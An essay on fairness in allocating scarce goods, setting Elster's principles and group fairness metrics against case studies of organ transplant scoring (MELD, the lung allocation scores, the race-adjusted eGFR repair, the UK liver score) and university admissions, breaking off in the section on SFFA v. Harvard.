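# Should AI fairness principles differ by allocation domain? Evidence from how institutions ration

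## The question, and the two ways of thinking about fairness behind it

Transplant programmes in the United States decide who gets the next kidney by giving patients points for medical criteria, such as tissue match, and for time on the waiting list. Armies that need only some of the available young men have often drawn lots instead, deliberately avoiding a close look at each candidate. Both methods are attempts to be fair in allocating a scarce good or a burden that few people want.

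Software increasingly helps with decisions of this kind. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, gives housing for homeless people, organs and food donations as examples. Designers of these systems have to decide what counts as fair. They can follow the rule of the institution that uses the system, which may put need first in one place and merit first in another, or they can apply a single measure to every institution. Following local rules may leave a society with rules that are incoherent as a whole, while a single measure may fit some institutions badly.

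Social scientists have studied how institutions ration, and computer scientists have developed statistical tests of whether an algorithm treats groups alike. Both bodies of work bear on the choice, but there is little connection between them. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) criticize research on fair machine learning for drawing mostly on anti-discrimination law and often leaving out the question of who should get how much.

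### Local justice

The study of rationing takes its name from the political theorist Jon Elster's 1992 book *Local Justice*. Elster defined his subject as the "decentralized in-kind allocation of scarce goods and necessary burdens" (quoted in Pies and Viebranz, 2007, *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*). His *Desempleo y justicia local* (2003) lists cases including university places, kidneys, layoffs, intensive-care beds, wartime rations, adoption, public housing and sperm for artificial insemination. In each case, nobody can simply buy the good or pay to escape the burden. An allocation domain is a kind of good or burden together with the institutions that distribute it. An allocation principle is the ground on which an institution puts one person before another.

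Elster means three things by "local". First, the people who decide, such as a transplant team, an admissions officer or a personnel manager, are fairly independent of central authority. A higher authority usually fixes the total amount to be allocated and may restrict the criteria, but it does not pick the individuals. Second, they judge efficiency within their own field. Doctors avoid giving a kidney to a patient whose body will probably reject it, but they do not favour patients who could go back to work and stop costing the state money. Third, the allocation does not make up for bad luck elsewhere in life. A transplant doctor may take account of a patient's unusual genes, but will never move her up the list because she has just lost her job.

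Elster set out to describe which principles institutions use and explain why, so the fact that universities select on merit does not show that they should. The philosopher Michael Walzer had made the bolder claim that each kind of good has its own proper principle, but a catalogue of practices cannot prove that.

The catalogue has four families of pure principles, plus their mixtures. Egalitarian principles treat all candidates the same. An institution can divide the good equally, if the good can be divided. It can hold a lottery with equal chances, as medieval Geneva did to choose which priests would visit the plague house. Or it can rotate access, as some nurseries do by offering every child two of the five years before school.

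Time-based principles, such as queues, waiting lists and length of service, reward waiting or staying. In a queue, people have to stand and wait. A waiting list leaves them free to do other things but, as Pies and Viebranz note, is easier to corrupt. Length of service is hard for anyone to manipulate.

Status-based principles allocate by personal characteristics such as age, sex, nationality, place of residence or occupation. In many Norwegian municipalities, for example, the children of nursery teachers get preference for nursery places. Most countries forbid institutions from refusing people because of biological traits such as race, but allow them to give preference based on those traits.

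Situation-based principles are the most relevant to prediction software, and Elster sorts them by time. Merit depends on what a person did in the past, need on how the person is doing now, and efficiency on what will happen later. For Elster, efficiency can mean giving a good either to the people who will benefit most from it themselves or to the people from whom others will benefit most. Doctors in the Second World War followed the second approach when they gave scarce penicillin to soldiers with venereal disease, who could return to the front, ahead of gravely wounded soldiers, who had more to gain from it.

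Institutions rarely apply any of these principles alone, and Elster calls mixture "the virtually exceptionless rule in local justice". The most common method is a points system, which scores people on several criteria and combines the scores into one ranking. The United States Army used one in 1945 to decide which soldiers to send home first, giving credit for combat medals (merit) and for a wife and children (need). An institution can also use a second criterion only to break ties, or set a threshold on one criterion and choose by another among those who pass. Dutch medical schools have run a weighted lottery in which they admitted the best applicants outright, rejected the weakest, and gave everyone in between a chance in proportion to their grades.

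How an institution combines its criteria is itself a moral choice. Most points systems give a candidate with x on one criterion and y on another a score of a·x + b·y, with fixed weights a and b, so an extra unit of x is worth the same amount of y for everybody. Suppose an employer weighs ability against number of children in choosing whom to keep. Elster thinks it should take a bigger advantage in ability to outweigh the gap between no children and one than the gap between nine and ten. That requires a formula such as the product x^a · y^(1−a) rather than a weighted sum. Similarly, if an institution sets the threshold for its first criterion so high that few people meet it, the second criterion hardly matters, whatever the written policy implies.

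So a statement like "organ programmes go by need" is shorthand for how those programmes weight several considerations, and two domains can recognise the same considerations but weight them very differently. The taxonomy also has no predictive theory. Roth (1993), an economist reviewing Elster's book, observed that the material had yielded no concise set of organising principles, and said Elster was quick to stress this himself.

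### Need, best outcome and greatest gain

Das formalizes the part of this catalogue that depends on facts about individuals. Das assumes that a single number, w, captures how well off a person is. Each candidate then has two values of w, one without the good and one after receiving it, and three principles follow.

- The need principle gives the good to whoever has the lowest w without it. Das cites homelessness services in most of the United States, which try to serve the most vulnerable first.
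- The best-outcome principle gives it to whoever will have the highest w after receiving it. An elite public school that admits the most gifted children works this way, even if the school itself adds little.
- The greatest-gain principle gives it to whoever has the largest difference between the two. Battlefield triage is the standard case: medics pass over those who will recover anyway and those they cannot save.

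Take one indivisible good, three candidates and a welfare scale from 0 to 10.

| Candidate | Without the good | With the good | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Under the need principle, A gets the good; under best outcome, C does; and under greatest gain, B does. All three rules use the same facts, and more accurate data would not settle the disagreement.

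Greatest gain also produces the largest total here. The total rises from 13 points to 18 if B receives the good, but only to 15 if either of the others does. Das says that none of the three rules is better in every situation, even though greatest gain can look like the rational rule and the other two like sentiment. Transplant programmes commonly put sicker patients first, even where treating healthier ones earlier might save more life overall. Das explains that people also lose something, which the table doesn't count, when they know a system could abandon them at their worst moment.

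A and C both gain 2 points, so an institution that counts only what the good adds has no reason to prefer either, even though A is near the bottom of the scale and C is near the top. According to *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026), the overwhelming majority of technical work on fair allocation ignores starting positions and judges an allocation only by how it distributes the resource.

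The principles also require different knowledge about real people. To allocate by need, an institution has to estimate how each person will do without help, while to allocate by best outcome, it has to predict how each will do with help. Allocating by greatest gain requires both, and nobody can observe both for the same person. If the table forecasts a level of 9 for B after treatment but the true level is 5, B gains only 1, and the good has gone to the person who benefits least. Das warns that this kind of prediction is especially hard when few people of a certain type have received a service before.

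A tidy scale for w, from 0 to 10, exists only in examples. *Local justice and interpersonal comparisons* (Elster, 2012) notes that institutions sometimes compare people by their welfare, but more often by proxies for it. Liver programmes have used the MELD score, which measures how severe the disease is, and homelessness services have used the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability questionnaire whose validity is in doubt.

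### Three tests of equal treatment between groups

Computer scientists who study fairness mostly start instead with a system that already predicts something, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend, and compare how it treats two groups, such as women and men. They make this comparison with statistical tests called group fairness metrics, three of which dominate the debate.

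Demographic parity holds when the system selects the same share of each group. American employment law has a looser standard, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

Equal error rates hold when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the relevant property who are selected. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property who are refused.

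Calibration holds when a given score means the same thing for everyone. If the system gives 100 women and 100 men each a 70% chance of repaying, about 70 of the women and about 70 of the men should repay.

All three sound like things a fair system should have, but the trouble began when people demanded them together. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's supporters replied, also correctly, that its scores were calibrated.

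Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short piece of algebra. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that has the property. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those people whom the system selects. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of selected people who really have the property. In a group of N people the system then correctly selects TPR × p × N. For every correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Divide the wrong selections by the (1 − p) × N people who lack the property, and the result is the false positive rate:

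FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups and p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. The only escapes are a system that never selects anyone wrongly and one that selects nobody correctly. Put in 0.8 for both PPV and TPR, and take 1,000 people from each group:

| | Group 1 (p = 0.5) | Group 2 (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the property | 500 | 200 |
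| Selected correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Selected wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Lack the property | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A person who lacks the property is four times as likely to be wrongly selected in group 1 as in group 2. The system also violates demographic parity, since it selects half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2.

Correcting any of these differences between the groups creates another. If the system lowered group 1's false positive rate to 0.05 while still finding the same 400 people, it could make only 25 wrong selections, and its selections would be right 94% of the time in group 1 but 80% in group 2. If it selected half of each group, it would pick 500 people from group 2, where only 200 have the property, so at least 60% of those selections would be wrong. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.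 According to the formula, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Strictly, the identity concerns predictive parity (equal PPV), which is close to calibration but not identical to it. If a score has only two values, yes and no, calibration implies equal PPV, but equal PPV does not imply calibration. In the table, 20% of the people refused in group 1 have the property, compared with 5% of those refused in group 2, so a "no" means something different in the two groups. With graded scores, a calibrated system can fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off.

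The conflict remains despite the technicality. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a calibrated score can have the same average in both groups among people with the property, and also among people without it, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a human committee that assigns probabilities as well as to an algorithm.

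*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result by showing that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of the three tests, if the tests apply to the whole range of scores. Calibration and demographic parity, for example, conflict because calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, here 0.5 and 0.2, while parity requires the two averages to be equal. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, because whenever the two groups' data differ at all, the system fails some criterion outside the list.

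These theorems show that somebody has to choose among the tests, but they don't establish how to choose. Nor do they prove that fairness is impossible, though some people read them that way. Whether selection brings a benefit or a burden is clearly relevant to the choice. A false positive in sentencing means harsher treatment for a person who would not have reoffended, while in a support programme it means help for somebody who would have managed without it.

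Kuppler and colleagues connect the metrics with Elster's principles by dividing an institution's work into a decision task and a prediction task. The decision task is to set a rule of the form "give this amount to a person if and only if the person has attribute Y". The prediction task is to estimate Y when nobody can observe it yet. Allocation principles belong to the decision task because they determine what Y should be, while the metrics mostly measure how the estimates and selections differ across groups. A university could therefore satisfy a metric while ranking applicants on something it shouldn't consider. Kuppler and colleagues also argue that the metrics that implement equality of opportunity suit only allocation by desert.

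### Four ways an AI system can carry a principle

A system can "follow the need principle" in several senses. The principle can be the objective the system optimises, a constraint on that objective, a disposition the system picked up in training, or an instruction to apply the institution's own rule.

*Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) writes allocation as an optimisation problem. Each person i has a predicted benefit ŷᵢ and receives a share zᵢ between 0 and 1. The objective is to maximise the sum of ŷᵢ × zᵢ, and the constraint is that the shares add up to no more than the budget B. The same code can follow different principles depending on what ŷ measures. If ŷ is each person's predicted gain, the system follows greatest gain. If it is their predicted level after allocation, the system follows best outcome, and if it is how badly off they would be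 without help, the system follows need.

The constraint in that problem limits the gap between two groups in average predicted benefit per member. In the example with three candidates, if the objective is predicted gain and there is no constraint, B gets the good for certain, for a predicted gain of 5. If A and C belong to one group and B to the other, the constraint can require equal average benefit, with each candidate's share treated as a chance in a lottery. B's chance then drops to one in six, A and C split the other five sixths, and the expected gain falls to 2.5. The effect is extreme because the groups are so small, but it shows that a constraint can override most of the principle in the objective.

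How well a constraint holds also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the system predicts that B will gain 5 and B gains only 2, the average benefit is 0.83 in one group and 0.33 in the other, although the predicted averages were equal. Institutions can use the same kind of measure to evaluate past policies as well as to constrain new ones. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of measures designed for both purposes in services such as housing for homeless people.

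A disposition is harder to identify than an objective. Nobody writes an allocation formula into a general language model, but the model will still answer if a user describes three patients and asks who should get the bed. The principle behind its answer comes from training. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the fairness judgments of many models with those of people in matched scenarios. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did, yet behaved more selfishly, and their judgments changed with the framing of the information. Fine-tuning on current datasets did little to align them with human judgments. An auditor can read the formula for an objective and object to it, but has to infer the principle behind a disposition from the model's behaviour, and that principle may change with the wording of the question.

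A system working under an instruction is meant to apply the institution's principle, such as a points table, an order of service or a lottery, rather than one of its own. How well that works depends on the rule. Elster calls a procedure robust if it leaves the people who run it no discretion and the people who want the good no room to manipulate it. He sees a long drift towards such procedures, much of it driven by scandal. A robust rule is easy for a machine to apply, but a machine that follows it to the letter will do so even where the rule no longer serves its purpose. Roth reports that doctors in the United States began putting unborn foetuses on the transplant waiting list to build up waiting time for them, until the authorities changed the rules. Many institutional rules also contain words such as "hardship" or "promise" that call for judgment. When a language model has to score an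 applicant's hardship from 1 to 5, its own disposition determines whatever the instruction leaves open.

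## Organ transplants: weighing need against benefit

### From a committee in Seattle to published formulas

In 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner and his colleagues began using a shunt, a tube left in a patient's arm, that let them connect the same person to an artificial kidney repeatedly. Kidney failure had until then been fatal. Patients could now survive on regular dialysis, but there were very few machines. Scribner (2002) recalled that two committees decided who got a place. A panel of physicians judged which applicants were medically and psychiatrically suitable, and seven anonymous people then chose among those who passed.

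*Life* magazine described the seven in a 1962 article, which the kidney-medicine site NephJC reproduces. They were laymen who had made their choice five times so far, and the magazine estimated that they had a place for one patient in 50. They considered marital status, number of dependants, income, education, occupation and future potential. In Elster's terms, these criteria were mostly about efficiency, measured by the benefit to other people, though they also partly rewarded past conduct. Critics called this a judgment of social worth, which became the usual term for it.

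The committee was not replaced by a better rule, because in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for the treatment of nearly every American with kidney failure, which left little to ration. Funding could not end the shortage of organs, because the number of donors limits the supply. Transplant programmes kept the first half of the Seattle procedure, so doctors at each hospital still decide whom to put on the list. The programmes replaced the second half with published formulas that leave out a patient's job, family and character. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes these formulas under the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency.

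### Livers: the sickest first

Since 2002 the American rule for most adults who need a liver has been the MELD score, short for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. It estimates the risk that a patient will die within about three months without a transplant. The original version used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin and creatinine are waste products that build up as the liver and kidneys fail, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, a creatinine of 1.8 and an INR of 1.5 scores 22, while a patient with values of 2, 1.3 and 1 scores 12 and has to wait.

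This is close to a pure need rule. The formula includes nothing about what happens after the operation, so a frail patient of 68 and a strong one of 30 with the same blood test results get the same score. In practice, though, doctors can decline to list someone who is too ill to survive surgery, and patients with liver cancer, whose blood tests can look almost normal, can get extra points. The version the network adopted in 2023 adds sodium, albumin and the patient's sex. Women receive 1.33 extra points, partly because creatinine comes from muscle and tends to make their kidneys look healthier than they are. To treat equal need equally, the designers had to put a group characteristic into the formula, which is relevant to the discussion of race below.

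### Lungs: a mixture, and who sets the proportions

A lung programme that followed need alone would give many lungs to people who would soon die even with a transplant. Until 2005, the United States allocated lungs by waiting time, which neglected urgency and favoured patients whose diseases progressed slowly enough for them to survive the wait. The 2005 Lung Allocation Score combined urgency with benefit, using two predictions described in OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Allocation Score*. WL is the number of days a patient is expected to live during the next year without a transplant, and PT is the number expected during the first year after one.

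Benefit = PT − WL

Raw score = Benefit − WL = PT − 2 × WL

Lung Allocation Score = 100 × (Raw score + 730) / 1095

The first line is the greatest-gain principle. The second subtracts WL again to give extra weight to need, and the last rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. The formula can also be read as a mixture of best outcome (PT) and need (WL) in which a day on the waiting list counts double. Greatest gain combines the same two principles in equal parts, so the argument over lungs has always been about how much weight to give each one.

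Both predictions come from survival models. The calculation raises a baseline patient's survival curve to a power that depends on the actual patient's characteristics. In OPTN's worked example, a 51-year-old with emphysema has a power of about 3.08. The baseline patient has a 99.4% chance of being alive at the end of the year, so this patient's chance is 0.994 to the power of 3.08, or 98.3%. Adding up the survival probabilities over the year gives a WL of 361.7 days. PT is only 346.6 days, so by the score's measure this patient would lose 15 days of life by having a transplant. Most of the risk of surgery comes early and much of the benefit comes after the first year, but the 2005 score counted only the first year. The patient still scores 32.3 and stays on the list.

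In 2023 the network replaced this score with the Composite Allocation Score, which forecast survival for five years after transplant instead of one and gave urgency and outcome equal weight. Lungs were the first organ to move to what OPTN (2021) called continuous distribution. The network had previously sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and used the score only to rank people inside each group. Under the new system, distance became one of the factors that determined a patient's points. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the 2023 weights and the revised weights that took effect in May 2026.

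| Source of points | 2023 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Outcome: expected survival over five years with one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a match rare (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.9 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

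HRSA's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* sets out how each characteristic becomes a rating between 0 and 1, which the network then multiplies by the weight. For the two main components the formulas are:

Urgency rating = (25^(1 − WL/365) − 1) / 24

Outcome rating = PT / 1826, where PT now covers five years

Ruth and Paul are hypothetical adults with the same blood type, height and antibodies, and neither has donated an organ. Ruth can expect 100 days of life in the next year without a transplant and 1,240 days in the five years after one. Paul can expect 300 days without a transplant and 1,500 after one. Ruth's hospital is 700 nautical miles from the donor, and Paul's is 50. The points below leave out biology, where the two are equal, and use the 2026 distance scale for both sets of weights, so that only the weights differ.

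| | Ruth, 2023 weights | Paul, 2023 weights | Ruth, 2026 weights | Paul, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.7 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Outcome | 17.0 | 20.5 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Closeness | 5.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 32.2 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 34.9 |

Ruth ranks first under the 2023 weights and Paul ranks first under the 2026 weights, although nothing about either patient has changed. Paul would also have ranked first before 2023, however urgent Ruth's case was, because he was in the nearer group. Continuous distribution reversed that order, and moving five of the 100 points from the patients' condition to the donor's location was enough to restore it.

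The curve in the urgency rating matters as much as the weights. Under the 2026 weights, losing one expected day on the waiting list raises Ruth's score about as much as gaining seven days of life after the transplant. For Paul, the rate is closer to one for one. Elster objected to fixed rates of exchange in points systems, and this variation is roughly what he asked for. The network achieves it with a weighted sum by applying a curve to the ratings before adding them.

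Some of the largest components of the score have little to do with medical prediction. One of HRSA's worked examples is a 16-year-old who is expected to survive 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant and gets 0.17 points for urgency. Another is a 69-year-old who is expected to survive 200 days. The teenager totals 67.6 points and the older patient 40.7. Being a child accounts for 18.9 points of that gap, and being very hard to match accounts for most of the rest. The older patient gets 4.7 points for having once donated an organ, which rewards past conduct as Seattle notoriously did, but much more narrowly.

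To set these weights, according to Valapour, OPTN ran several rounds of revealed-preference analysis, which infers weights from the choices people make between hypothetical patients. Its lung committee then asked for simulations of different weights for urgency, outcome and efficiency. The weights were not derived from a theory of justice. The trade magazine RT reported early results showing that patients in the most urgent 5% were three times less likely to die on the waiting list than under the system in force before 2017. That comparison also includes the effect of a 2017 change in geographic rules, so the new score can't account for all of the improvement.

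The 2026 change was instead a response to poor compliance. In October 2025 HRSA found that hospitals and organ agencies were increasingly placing lungs outside the official order, and that the rise coincided with the 2023 score. In November OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to put more weight on distance, hoping that shorter and simpler offers would improve compliance. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, says the network's lung committee unanimously opposed the change. A study by researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, also covered by RT, modelled the new weights and found that they would affect nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates, with patients of blood type O among those who lose most. According to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, the new weights apply to everyone on the list. The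 board was to vote again on making them permanent after public comments closed on 3 July 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026).

Need and benefit both lost points to logistics, so I would not call this a dispute between the two. The shift puts Ruth at a disadvantage, even if no one on the board thinks her claim is weaker than before.

### Kidneys: who gets credit for waiting

Dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive for years, so programmes can let people queue. Waiting time is "one of the most important factors in getting a kidney", according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The rule that OPTN (2013) announced added an outcome criterion, giving the fifth of adults with the longest expected survival after a transplant priority for the best fifth of kidneys. Patients also get credit for time they spent on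 dialysis before a hospital listed them, which helps people whose doctors referred them late.

Waiting time works as a stand-in for need because most patients get sicker while they wait. Roth mentions that doctors were listing foetuses for heart transplants. But a foetus with a defective heart often does not deteriorate before birth, because the mother's circulation supports it, so it could gain priority without becoming more ill. The babies and children it was competing with had gained theirs while getting worse. In doing their best for their own patients, the doctors changed who was on the list and therefore how the old rule allocated hearts. Roth concludes that the history of a rule's amendments may be a better guide to its purpose than its text.

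There is now a similar concern about lung transplants. In a public comment on the HRSA proposal, Neeraj Sinha argues that when doctors see that moderately ill patients get no priority, they learn to refer everyone later, when patients are sicker and gain less from a transplant. Sinha admits that the effect on survival is hard to prove.

Tissue matching put Black patients at a disadvantage even though nobody manipulated it. The immune system recognises foreign tissue by proteins on the surface of cells, called antigens, and a kidney that shares the recipient's antigens tends to last longer. The American points system therefore favoured close matches. But antigens differ in frequency between populations, and most donors were white. Suppose 30% of white people and 10% of Black people carry antigen X, while 10% of white people and 30% of Black people carry antigen Y. Among 100 donors, 80 of them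 white and 20 Black, 26 carry X and 14 carry Y. A patient with X will find a match almost twice as often as a patient with Y, and patients with Y are disproportionately Black. Real matching involves several antigens at once, which widens the gap.

As a result, Black patients received fewer kidneys, even though the rule did not mention race and served a legitimate medical aim. The rule would have passed a calibration test, because matched kidneys did last longer, but failed a test of demographic parity. Neither test could determine how many extra years of kidney function justify how many lost transplants. As anti-rejection drugs improved, matching provided less benefit, and in 2003 the network dropped the points for one of the main antigen groups, HLA-B, but kept those for another, HLA-DR.

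### The race adjustment and its repair

The formula for estimating kidney function itself included race. Doctors usually use creatinine levels to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, and the result is called the eGFR. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), researchers modified the standard equation in 1999 to raise the result for Black patients, based on studies with few Black participants and a false theory about their creatinine levels. A version widely used from 2009 multiplied Black patients' estimates by about 1.16.

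Before dialysis, a patient can accumulate waiting time only once their eGFR falls to 20 or below. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a result of 22 under the old equation and 19 without the race multiplier. This patient was sick enough to qualify, but the multiplier kept them from accumulating waiting time. Healio (2021) reported on a study in which Black patients with adjusted values became eligible a median of half a year later than Black patients with unadjusted values.

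In Kuppler and colleagues' terms, the fault lay in the prediction task. The allocation principle was the same for everybody, with waiting time counted from a fixed threshold of illness. The race adjustment was meant to calibrate the estimate across races, but it was based on bad evidence. MELD's extra points for women also adjust a creatinine-based score by group, but they make the score more likely to recognise hidden illness. A blanket ban on group characteristics would therefore have removed both the harmful race adjustment and the helpful adjustment for women.

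OPTN banned race from the eGFR calculation in July 2022. The ban did not restore waiting time that people had already lost, so in December its board ordered hospitals to search their lists and backdate the waiting time of every Black candidate who could show an earlier qualifying result. According to Poff, the committees behind the proposal had first planned to make this voluntary, but public comments overwhelmingly favoured making it mandatory. The committees also disagreed about whether to include patients already on dialysis. Some members objected that late referral happens to people of every race, so it would be unfair to compensate only one group for it. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could itself be the reason for a late referral, and the final policy included dialysis patients.

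Researchers at three Boston hospitals studied transplants from January 2022 to June 2025, and the Inquirer reports their main results. More than 21,000 Black candidates received waiting-time credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years, when the average wait is three to five years. Of these candidates, 7,484 received a kidney during the study. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, and it remained highest for white patients. A commentary published with the study interpreted this as a sign that the policy had not harmed anyone else. I am less sure, because the total number of transplants was growing at the time, and in any queue for a fixed number of kidneys, someone who moves up passes someone else. The figures support the conclusion that any harm to other groups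 was too small to detect.

The repair also depended on old medical records, and fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had never had a kidney test before their kidneys failed, so people who had seen the fewest doctors were the least able to prove they had been wronged. Some hospitals also had more staff than others to search for records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Only 109 got time back, between one month and 21 years each, and 104 had no usable laboratory record.

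### The UK liver score and the young

Britain used to offer livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and within each centre by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, switched to a national list for most livers and began ranking most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, moving the UK from the need principle to greatest gain. The score uses two models to predict a patient's survival over five years, one for staying on the waiting list and one for having a transplant, and subtracts the first prediction from the second.

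The score counts only the next five years of life, which can put younger patients at a disadvantage. A 30-year-old might expect to live 3 of those years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 62-year-old might expect 1.8 without and 4.2 with. The gains are 1.7 and 2.4 years, so the older patient gets the liver, even if the younger one would then have lived another 30 years and the older one another 10. The rule is meant to maximise years gained, but it works much like a need rule. Almost anyone who survives the operation gets close to the five-year maximum, so most of the difference between patients comes from how soon they would die without a liver, and older patients tend to die sooner.

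Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver no matter how ill they are. They criticize predictive decision-making in general and present this case as an example of its flaws. A BBC report quoted by Super Punch (2024) found that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives.

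The reply has some merit. Short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018, and mortality evened out across age groups as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients already waited longer than older ones before the score existed, though the gap has since widened. If older patients die faster while they wait, a programme can't equalise both waiting times and deaths between the age groups, and it is defensible to prefer equal deaths. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about the five-year limit. A programme whose stated aim is to maximise life-years should explain why it stops counting them so early, and "saving lives" doesn't explain this because it is a different objective.

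American lung doctors have the reverse complaint. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, told HRSA in May 2026 that the weight on five-year survival puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage, even though they benefit substantially from a transplant. Both countries include survival after transplant in their scores, and both used a five-year window. The scores favour different age groups because the British one subtracts the
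 years a patient would have lived without a transplant, which helps older patients, while the American one awards separate points for survival after transplant, which helps younger patients.

None of these official scores depends on the kind of machine learning that now dominates AI, and language models have been used to choose between kidney patients only in experiments. According to HRSA's guide, updated in May 2026, the lung predictions still come from survival models with fixed coefficients printed in the policy. For instance, each year of age adds about 0.028 to the sum that determines a patient's risk on the waiting list, and being able to manage daily life without help subtracts 0.598. The British score uses the same family of models, with 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

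A simple model can still be wrong or poorly understood. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) used the benefit score to argue that patients and doctors need to be able to see the basis of a decision. A 31-year-old woman with several genetic conditions had found out only by accident that the score existed. Her case, which the *Financial Times* investigated in November 2023, brought the score to wide attention.

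## University admissions: merit, and disputes over what it means

Universities mostly agree that they should select on merit, but they disagree about what merit is. Transplant programmes, by contrast, have workable measures of need and benefit, and argue about how to weigh them. One view of merit is that a place is a reward for past attainment, such as exam results. Another is that universities should pick the applicants who will do best on the course or later in the profession. That requires a prediction, so in Elster's scheme it counts as efficiency rather than merit. Many American universities also try to build a varied class, and admit some applicants partly for what they will add to it.

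Exam grades make the first two views hard to tell apart, because they reflect past work and also help predict future work. Elster writes, in a passage that Pies and Viebranz quote, that institutions often promise to reward past conduct because the promise changes how people behave. A university that announces a grade requirement gives pupils a reason to study, even if the grades predict nothing.

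### How Yale used neutral rules in the 1920s

Between 1900 and 1922 the Jewish share of Harvard's undergraduates rose from 7% to 22%, and the university's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, proposed a cap of 15%. Pies and Viebranz, following Elster, describe a public scandal in 1923 over quotas that Harvard had introduced, but according to The Forward's *American Jews must stand by Asian Americans being kept out of Yale*, Harvard never imposed an open quota.

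Yale wanted the same result without the scandal. It refused financial aid to poor applicants and sought geographic diversity, which reduced the number of students from New York, a populous state with many Jewish families. Neither policy mentioned religion, but Elster says Yale intended both to keep Jewish applicants out.

Yale officials were frank about this among themselves. daughternumberthree's blog post *Keeping Jews Out of Yale* (2014) quotes the chairman of admissions, who thought it would be better publicity to "speak of selection and of the rigid enforcement of high standards" than of limiting numbers. Yale's figures from October 1921 showed that Jewish students did better academically than their classmates, so Yale would have admitted more of them under stricter academic standards. Officials proposed to consider "personality and character" as well. The same figures showed that the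 senior societies admitted no Jewish students. An admissions officer who took club life as evidence of character would therefore include the clubs' prejudice in the assessment of merit.

Many universities now seek geographic diversity for innocent reasons, and nobody could distinguish their rule from Yale's by reading it. The evidence against Yale comes from its letters and from the rule's effect on one group. A demographic parity test might have detected that effect, but only if someone had recorded applicants' religion.

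### American selection after SFFA v. Harvard

American universities later used the make-up of the class as a reason to admit more minority students. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that universities breach the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause if they favour applicants because of their race. Universities can still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, provided they treat it as evidence of that person's character or abilities.

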